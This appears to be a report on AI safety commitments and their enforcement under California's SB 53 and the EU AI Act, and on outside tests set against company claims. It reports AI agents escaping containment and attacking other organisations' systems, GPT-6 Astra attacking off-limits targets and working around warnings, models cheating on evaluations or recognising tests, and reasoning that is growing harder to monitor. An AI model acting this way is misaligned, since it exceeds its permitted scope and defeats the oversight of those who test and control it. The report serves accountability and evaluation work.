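Anthropic presents the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it has followed for years under the scaling policy, while critics see a retreat. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and other companies already followed, and gave the scaling policy as its example. But it then gave legal force to the compliance framework, which the Midas Project calls significantly thinner than the scaling policy.

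Companies have an ordinary legal reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires. Precise promises in the framework carry a risk of penalties, but a company can still make them in the voluntary policy. The drawback is that a regulator can't enforce them there. OpenAI made the same separation five months later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. The Midas Project reports two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

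Karnofsky also said he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. His remark about the pressure still matters for checking strict commitments, because a company can comply perfectly with "if a model can do X, we will pause" by never finding that a model can do X. A perfect record might mean only that the company required very strong evidence before making that finding. A checker therefore has to examine how the company decided what the model can do, as well as how it responded.

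Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024. They expected companies to discard scaling policies that became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the lost returns. In *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, written for the Midas Project, Kelly (2025) argued that even the older policy lacked the necessary rigour.

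Anthropic did not breach SB 53 by dropping its promise to pause, because the promise wasn't in its legal framework. Even if it had been, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing and justifying the change. Leaving the promise out of the framework mattered more before Anthropic dropped it. If the promise had been legally binding then, the Attorney General could have sued Anthropic for reaching a threshold and not pausing.

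### Who should write the rules

The Midas Project concludes that rules written by companies will converge on the weakest. It doubts that audits alone would help, since a company can easily pass an audit against a document that requires little. It suggests accounting as a model instead, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to find ways to achieve them.

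Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, thinks prescribing so little is arguably a strength of SB 53. According to the Midas Project's summary, he argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. In Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, he doubts that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more, but says this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

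There is decent evidence that companies have weakened their safety commitments. xAI replaced two numbers with a judgement, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's legal framework doesn't specifically promise misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Google, however, has strengthened its commitments in at least two respects. It published Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the company now tracks some risks earlier and commits to stronger security against misuse. So competition doesn't weaken every commitment, although promises that could delay a release seem the most vulnerable.

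MASK supports Ball's argument. If California had written xAI's limit into law in 2025, the state would have committed itself to a test that xAI modified within eight months and that critics thought had little to do with the risk in question. But the same history also supports the Midas Project, because xAI chose the test, changed it, decided that a failing score was acceptable, and then removed the limit, all without needing anyone else's agreement.

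Having legislators write the rules would not remove the pressure to weaken them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments of internal use with confidential summaries.

The Midas Project agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, so the two sides differ mainly over whether the technologists who do should work for the companies that have to follow them. Accounting is an imperfect model because an AI standards board would have to work with tests that change every few months. The board would also have to be created, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal minimum standards in their place.

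A law could require companies to state the date and version of each safety test, its margin of error, and any release condition they failed or did not test. These disclosures would have resolved most of the questions about xAI and Google, and legislators would not have had to choose a benchmark or a passing score.

More disclosure would not have saved Anthropic's commitment to pause, because Kaplan's explanation was that one company can't stop alone while its competitors continue. A rule that binds all of them could change that. Ball is right that lawmakers would struggle to say exactly when a model should trigger such a rule, but Anthropic gave up its commitment when each company was left to decide for itself.

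## The EU AI Office's first information requests, August 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models in the EU.

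Outsiders who checked OpenAI, xAI and Google could show that a system card lacked a result, but not whether the company had the result and withheld it. The AI Office can demand the missing material and fine a company that gives a misleading answer. The public benefits less directly because the answers normally stay confidential.

### How a case can run

Alder, the invented company, promised that its filter would block 95% of the requests in its own test set, and the filter then blocked 82% of an institute's requests. Suppose Alder also sells its model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. Its test log would still be the missing evidence.

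The AI Office would start with the documents Alder had already sent. Companies file their safety frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a secure platform the European Commission also uses for incident reports and notices about models with systemic risk. Alder's Model Report might give a blocking rate of 97% with little explanation of how the company got it.

The Office would probably raise this first in a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange about how a company assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice", and it held them for a year before it could compel anyone to answer. Alder could hand over the log at this stage, and the matter might end without anyone outside hearing about it.

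If Alder sent only a summary, the Office could demand the log under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. It needs careful wording, because if the Office asks only whether Alder tested its filter, Alder can truthfully answer yes. If the Office asks for every run of the test before release, with dates, results and the test questions, it would learn of an earlier run at 88% that Alder had left out.

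If Alder didn't reply, the Commission would issue a further request, and Alder would risk a fine if it ignored that one too, as Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. This may be why the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a "simple request" falsely but not for ignoring it, while a formal decision obliges it to reply.

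Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In Alder's case, the evaluators could run the company's test set and the institute's 200 requests through the same filter. If the filter blocked 97% of the first and 82% of the second, the difference between the two sets would explain the gap, and Alder would appear to have kept its log honestly. If it blocked 82% of both, Alder would have to explain why its log showed 97%.

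Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can order a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk, so an unsatisfactory reply to an information request isn't enough for that kind of order.

The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue first and legally bind the company to any commitments it offers. Alder could commit to blocking 95% of requests in a test set written by an independent body. That would be better than the promise in its framework, because Alder could no longer choose the questions or change the commitment on its own.

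The last step is a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. If Alder had a turnover of €2 billion, the ceiling would be €60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, so a company can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence. Christoph incorrectly gives a 1% ceiling for these failures.

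The Office could use the same powers to answer questions that the Midas Project could not. It could ask OpenAI whether the company estimated loss-of-control risk for GPT-6 Astra, and ask Google on which days it tested the model behind its Deep Think upgrade.

### How outside findings reach the Office

The institute that tested Alder's filter has no power to open an EU case, so it would need a way to bring its result to the Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that opened as enforcement began. People who work with a provider can report possible violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider through a second channel. Anyone can use the third, a complaint tool, but it covers providers of AI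 "systems" that the Office supervises.

In the AI Act, a system is a product such as a chatbot, but the duties at issue here mostly concern the underlying model. The Office supervises systems that come from the same company as their model, so the institute could complain about Alder's chatbot. It is less clear whether the institute could use the tool to allege that Alder had failed to assess its model's risks. A nonprofit that noticed a missing risk assessment would have the same difficulty. Either could write to the Office, but a channel for researchers' complaints about models would be an easy improvement.

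The scientific panel of 60 independent experts that advises the Office can also send it a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its reasons and can use information it gathered itself, which could include the institute's test.

An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it gives the Office a reason to evaluate a model for systemic risk even if the company has answered every question. This matters when a company's documents are in order but an outside test suggests that the model is dangerous. Alder's 82% might not be enough for an alert by itself. The panel would want to know whether the 36 requests that got through produced help that an attacker could use.

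Whistleblowers could tell the Office about a test that a company ran but left out of its Model Report. The Office could then ask for that test by name, which would make it much harder for the company to answer selectively. The Office promises to treat such tips confidentially, so there may be no public record of a successful one.

### What the Office asked in August

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv on 26 August. On safety, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked separate questions about copyright.

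*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who put the number of recipients at more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The report gives the impression that all of them had to answer questions about safety. In Euractiv's account, the figure of more than 30 applies to the copyright questions, and Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models were among the recipients. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which fits Euractiv's account better than Borak's. The safety questions therefore probably went to far fewer companies than the copyright questions.

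Press dates vary too. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported the letters on 1 September, a week after they went out, so a reader could easily think there was a second round.

The copyright questions followed from checking whether documents existed. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Anyone could notice a missing summary, but only the Commission could legally demand it. The safety questions cover matters that outsiders can barely see, as the table shows. Its last column lists the kind of evidence that would answer each question well.

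| Subject | What outsiders can usually see | What a good answer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against model theft | A general description in the safety framework | Who can reach the model weights, and any attempts to steal them |
| Access for outside evaluators | The evaluator's name and some results | How long the evaluator had, and whether it could test a version without refusals |
| Response to recommendations | Very little | Each recommendation, with the company's decision and reasons |
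| Monitoring after release | A description of the system | How much misuse the system caught, and how much it missed in tests |
| Copyright | The training-data summary, if there is one | How the company collected its data and respected objections |

Receiving a request is not evidence of a breach. Virkkunen said that some providers did not get one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise cites a report that the requests went mainly to firms without such informal contact. A company may therefore have received a request only because it had not answered an email, and the Office may not have sent one to a company that was already discussing serious problems with it privately.

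### The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies in close contact with the Office. Both had lost control of AI agents that then broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews article reporting that the companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, which it judged insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. If that account is right, the case followed the expected order, with a legal demand made after dialogue had failed.

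The European Commission has since confirmed, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that the Office sent requests to both companies. The Office asked about all instances in which models breached containment, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The scientific panel contributed questions. Asking about every instance was a good decision, because the companies could have left out other incidents if the Office had asked only about those in the news.

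The Commission also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This question goes beyond the incidents themselves, because a company might fix the vulnerability an agent used to escape and still be losing its ability to notice the next escape.

The companies could object that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of the law's limits, and lawyers in Constantin's article argue that the act's research exemption covers testing. The act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts as real-world testing is unsettled.

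The way the Commission framed its questions may help it avoid part of this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in Europe, and the act requires them to assess and reduce the risks of those models. If a company's containment failed during a test, the Office has good reason to ask whether the same weakness affects its products. It has a weaker case for demanding every detail of an experiment on a model the company never released.

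By early December, no fine, order or formal evaluation resulting from these requests was publicly known. In November, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, it urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

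The absence of a penalty after three months means little. Christoph points out that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases under those powers produced a fine in the first year. A better sign of progress would be how many companies answered in full and how many received a second request, which the Commission could publish without revealing anyone's secrets.

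### What signing the Code changes

A company that signs the Code of Practice has the same duties under Article 55 as before, but it can show that it complies by giving evidence that it follows the Code's measures, and the Office can concentrate on checking that evidence. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Christoph summarises, signatories also receive "increased trust". The act requires the Commission to take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

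A company that hasn't signed the Code must show for itself that it complies with the law. Suppose Alder had declined to sign and had given its outside evaluators five days with the model, although the Code asks for at least twenty business days. That alone would not put Alder in breach, but Alder would have to explain in its gap analysis why five days were enough, for example because the evaluators had tested a nearly identical model the month before. The Office could reject the explanation.

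Companies that sign a code still have to satisfy the Office. The act lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but only those that follow official European standards get a legal presumption of conformity. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, and both received formal requests. Signing mostly spares a company from arguing about which precautions it should take, so the Office has more time to ask whether the company took them.

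### The Office's staff and its task

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using the new powers had 36 people. The difference could come from the dates of the counts or from who was counted, and it doesn't affect the conclusion much.

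CSIS cited outside estimates that about 18 models were above the EU's compute threshold in May 2026, so the unit had roughly two people per model. They have to read the frameworks and Model Reports, hold the dialogues, write the requests, check the answers and prepare any evaluations. SaferAI needed four researchers to score twelve public frameworks, and no company lawyers contested the scores. Christoph adds that recent changes to the act gave the Office more products to supervise, and cites a recommendation from the nonprofit Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

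Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, joined the Office as lead scientific adviser, and the Commission has sought outside contractors for safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that more staff were coming. The Office is therefore far better equipped than the New York agency that reviewed hiring software without technical help.

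The AI Office is still too small to verify everything it receives. The open letter criticizes the act for resting its most demanding duties on companies' own declarations, and calls for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Office could get most of the benefit by checking a few claims thoroughly and without warning. It could rerun one important test from each company's Model Report every year, without telling the company in advance which one.

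### Who decides whether a justification is good enough

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, identifies a problem in the Code that more staff would not fix. Signatories must justify certain decisions, such as how they determine that a risk is acceptable, but the Code lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification to give. Martino Lena argues that many of these decisions are value judgements that companies present as technical method, so regulators and the public don't recognise that they can contest them.

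The clearest example is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it sometimes refused tasks during capability tests. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so OpenAI assumed that it could and counted refusals as successes.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous tasks. It completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30.

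| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 ÷ 70 | 57% |
| Count them as successes | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |

If the company's threshold is 60%, only the last method triggers the extra safeguards, so OpenAI's choice was the cautious one. Martino Lena accepts that it is defensible and that OpenAI disclosed it to some extent. But if the next version still completes 40 tasks and refuses only 10, its score drops to 50%, and a reader might conclude that it had become less capable when it had only refused fewer tasks.

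This example is more technical than Martino Lena suggests. A tester can remove most of the ambiguity by using a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse, which is one reason the Code lists that kind of access for outside evaluators. When no such version is available, or when it behaves differently from the released model, the tester still has to judge which mistake to risk.

Her second example is harder to settle with a better test. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model being well aligned. An experiment might measure how much of its ability to monitor the model OpenAI had lost, but it couldn't determine how much loss is acceptable. The Commission's questions about models that are harder to monitor suggest that the Office has already noticed this case.

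Martino Lena is right that the Code lets companies write the first version of the justification, but the Office doesn't have to accept it. The Office can use Article 91 to ask why OpenAI counted refusals as it did. It can then reject the answer and have experts test the model. If the dispute led to a fine, the EU's courts could review it. In practice, though, the Office can't ask about a choice until it knows the choice exists, and by then the model may have been on sale for months.

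The proposed remedy is for the Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life cycle where such choices arise. Companies would remain free to make their own decisions but would record what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office could then compare companies and ask the outliers to explain their decisions.

The list would also expose inconsistency within one company. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation when it was unsure about refusals, but it had earlier chosen the less cautious one when it was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. Listing both decisions under a heading such as "how we treat inconclusive results" would lead readers to ask why they differ, a question that doesn't arise from either system card alone.

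The proposal has weaknesses. Companies could fill every entry with phrases like "where appropriate". The Code also binds only the companies that sign it. If the list had 30 entries, a unit of about 40 people would have to read 540 explanations for 18 models. The taxonomy sets no minimum standard, so it would reveal bad choices without requiring companies to change them. If companies sent their entries only to the Office, outsiders would be no better able to contest them than they are now.

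A shorter list of requests for numbers would avoid much of this. For each choice that could change a safety decision, the company would report the result under the main alternative and state whether it would have crossed a threshold. For example, OpenAI would give Astra's scores with refusals counted both ways. OpenAI couldn't fill that entry with vague wording, a reviewer could check it against the test log in minutes, and the Office could focus on the cases where the two methods lead to different safeguards.

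## Outside tests set against company claims

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked an off-limits target in a test the company designed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the same model attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 simulated runs. Both results can be accurate, because the two tests put the model in different situations. To tell whether an outside result contradicts a company's claim, a checker needs to know exactly what the company claimed and what the outside test measured.

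*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims from normative ones. Another laboratory could check a descriptive claim, such as "The model refuses 94% of these prompts", by running the same prompts. Repeating a test can't settle a normative claim such as "The model is safe enough to release", because the answer depends on how much risk the company will accept. An outside test can weaken the case for a normative claim but can seldom prove it false.

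### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning roughly that it does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope.

Part of the support came from a test with extremely hard hacking puzzles. OpenAI planted a second route to the answer that involved attacking equipment around the puzzle but outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

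The institute's figure is in the same system card. Its test also used hard hacking tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, but the model appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra targeted software projects run by people unconnected to the task. This harmed nobody, because other AI models were simulating the internet. When the institute stated the task's limits more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs.

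Those 499 are runs, not separate tasks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the institute's report, describes 100 scenarios run five times each, so the 499 are probably the full set with one run missing. The distinction affects the margin of error. It would be about 3 percentage points either way if every run were independent, but about 6 if all five runs of a scenario always ended alike, because the test would then amount to only 100 independent trials.

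The institute's own report, published on 28 September, gave results from a more realistic simulation. Astra now reached the most serious stage of an attack in 29% of runs. The report also included a comparison missing from OpenAI's card. Sol reached that stage in 6% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though the institute tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

| Test, with production safeguards off | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
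|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted equipment near a hacking puzzle | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or refused access in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on outsiders, as given in the system card | UK AISI | Not given | 12% |
| Attacks on outsiders, most serious stage, improved simulation | UK AISI | 6% | 29% |

The institute did not repeat OpenAI's planted-equipment test, so the 0% result is unchallenged, but the claim about staying within scope needs a qualification. OpenAI has decent evidence that Astra usually behaves better than Sol. It built the test with office warnings after Astra's training had finished, so it could not have trained the model on it. It also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra against 73 for Sol. But the institute found that Astra did worse in a situation modelled on real incidents.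 Astra may be the "most aligned" model on average, but that description may be a poor guide for a customer running it on security work with an open internet connection.

OpenAI could point out that the institute had switched off the filters that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. In the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs and received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Some of the attacks may therefore have happened because the instruction was vague and no human was there to clarify it. This doesn't explain the runs in which Astra recognised the reply as automated and went ahead, or those in which it had already concluded that the target was out of scope.

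Differences in skill complicate the comparison with Sol too. Some runs ended because the model used up its budget before getting past an early technical obstacle. A more capable model gets further in the same time, so part of the gap between 6% and 29% may come from ability rather than willingness.

On hacking ability, the apparent disagreement runs in the opposite direction, with OpenAI rating Astra as more dangerous than one outside tester's results suggest. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", which it defines as able to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets".

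This is weak evidence against the rating. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently, and a failed attack may only mean that the tester needed more time or better tools. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later reported that Astra solved a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. One such success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but when a test fails, another tester might still be able to draw the ability out.

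### Why two scores for one model can differ

An older gap between a company's score and an outside test shows how several causes can act together. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Current models score much higher than both results.

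OpenAI's 25% score came from a version of o3 and a setting that customers did not get. The company had tuned the released model for use in products, and it had given the tested version much more computation. Epoch AI's problem set also grew from 180 to 290 problems between the two tests. OpenAI had not made its score up, and its original chart included a lower figure, obtained with less computation, that was close to what Epoch AI later found.

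A tester who wants to know what a customer could do with a model should leave the safeguards on. To find out what the model might do if someone stole it or defeated the safeguards, the tester has to turn them off. These tests measure different things, so their results can't be compared directly.

The effort put into a test can affect the score as much as the model does. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computation AI agents could use changed both their measured ability and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. A company with more computing power may therefore get a higher score from the same model than an outside tester does, even if both are careful.

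Scoring rules alone can create large gaps between results. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. If the tester reports the average, it scores 10%. If the tester gives it 16 attempts and counts at least one success as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. OpenAI used this more generous rule in a test of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it is reasonable when a single successful attack is enough to do harm. Testers also have to decide whether a model that cheated to get the answer solved the task. The institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

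Two outside testers sometimes appear to disagree because they measured different things. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI found it comparable to leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI's figure combines several subjects, including mathematics and software engineering, while UK AISI's covers only hacking.

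### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Checkers usually look for companies that understate danger, but a company that calls a model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's capability, so that claim deserves the same scrutiny.

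Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Exploiting a flaw means turning a mistake in a program into a working attack, which is a different skill from finding the mistake.

Exploiting a software flaw is easier to score than finding one, because an attack either works or it doesn't. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so testers have no complete list to score discoveries against. A long list of new flaws may come from a better model, more computation, or more people checking the model's suggestions. To isolate the model's contribution, a tester would give an older model the same code, computation and human help, and compare the lists.

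Epoch AI's review supports half of Anthropic's claim and leaves the other half unproven, though it doesn't show that Mythos was no better at finding flaws. The review used public evidence and ran no new tests, so it could only be as good as what others had published. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report on Mythos and relied substantially on internal methods to assess the model's abilities. They chose this example because Anthropic's disclosure was otherwise the most cooperative they could find.

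UK AISI tested the model and found continued improvement on individual hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, which independently supports the claim that something important had changed. By early May the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap is too small to rank the two models, but it shows that Anthropic's model was no longer exceptional on those tasks.

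### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes much less about safety than OpenAI or Anthropic, so there are few company claims to check against outside tests of its models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company was due to let anyone download it. It is the latest detailed CAISI result discussed here. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has since posted a news item about GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

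In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The most capable US models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In another test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

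Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. But the testers had deliberately disabled the safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability, so the test compared the models' hacking skills and not their safeguards. NIST (2025) reported an earlier CAISI test that did compare safeguards directly. When testers used a common trick to get past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US reference models.

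UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. They ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on the 41 browser flaws alone. With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could also be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

These scores are of little use for checking Moonshot's compliance, because without a published threshold no one can tell whether one in ten crossed it. A regulator could still use them to decide what to ask the company, especially if it sells the model in the EU.

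Once a developer like Moonshot publishes a model's weights, researchers can examine the model without the company's permission and study its internal workings as well as its answers. But any warning then comes too late to prevent release. As UK AISI notes, users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and copy it to private systems, and the developer can't withdraw it.

### What a clean result can prove

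A test with no failures sounds conclusive, but the number of trials limits what it can show. Suppose a model fails at random with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through 100 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

A model that fails 3% of the time would pass a 100-trial test with no failures about once in every 20 attempts. If people used it a million times in similar situations, it would fail about 30,000 times. When a larger test finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

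The same calculation applies when a test suggests that a model lacks an ability. Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks.

Repeated trials can make a test look larger than it is. If the 100 trials consist of 20 scenarios run five times each, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the test has only 20 independent results. The ceiling then rises from 3% to about 14%.

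OpenAI's zero for Astra probably comes from a fairly large test. The company reports that another behaviour occurred in 0.2% of Astra's runs on the planted-equipment test, a rate that would take at least 400 runs to observe. If the zero comes from that many runs, the true rate on this test is probably below 1%. But the test used only two planted services, so even a thousand more runs would reveal little about how Astra treats other targets. OpenAI added a warning about this to the system card six days after release, and the institute's 12% result shows that the warning was needed.

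### Models that recognise tests

A larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Apollo Research found no false data labels in 20,000 runs of one Astra experiment where the prompts explained the harm bad data would do. By the calculation above, the true rate in that experiment is below about 0.015%. But Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples.

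The problem seems to be getting worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and on this evidence the warning applies to American models as well.

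A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not show how often Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour. We would also need to know how often the same model has that suspicion in ordinary use. If it were nearly as often, the suspicion could hardly explain a difference between tests and real work. In a rough comparison from OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

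Awareness can also make a model look worse. Astra often reasoned about whether the institute's internet was real, and Souly and colleagues think it may have attacked partly because it believed nobody could get hurt. They still find the results concerning. An earlier UK AISI hacking evaluation gives some reason to agree, because agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs. Almost all of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the evaluation doesn't show what Astra would do, but it does show that agents don't always hold back when the internet connection is real.

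Testers can reduce the problem by making simulations more realistic and by separately analysing the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. OpenAI did this with the coding tasks, and Astra's advantage over Sol remained. This is useful evidence, but the analysis can detect only suspicion that appears in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra has become better at controlling that reasoning, so the absence of written suspicion is less reassuring than it would have been with an earlier model.

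### Who gets to test, and who publishes the result

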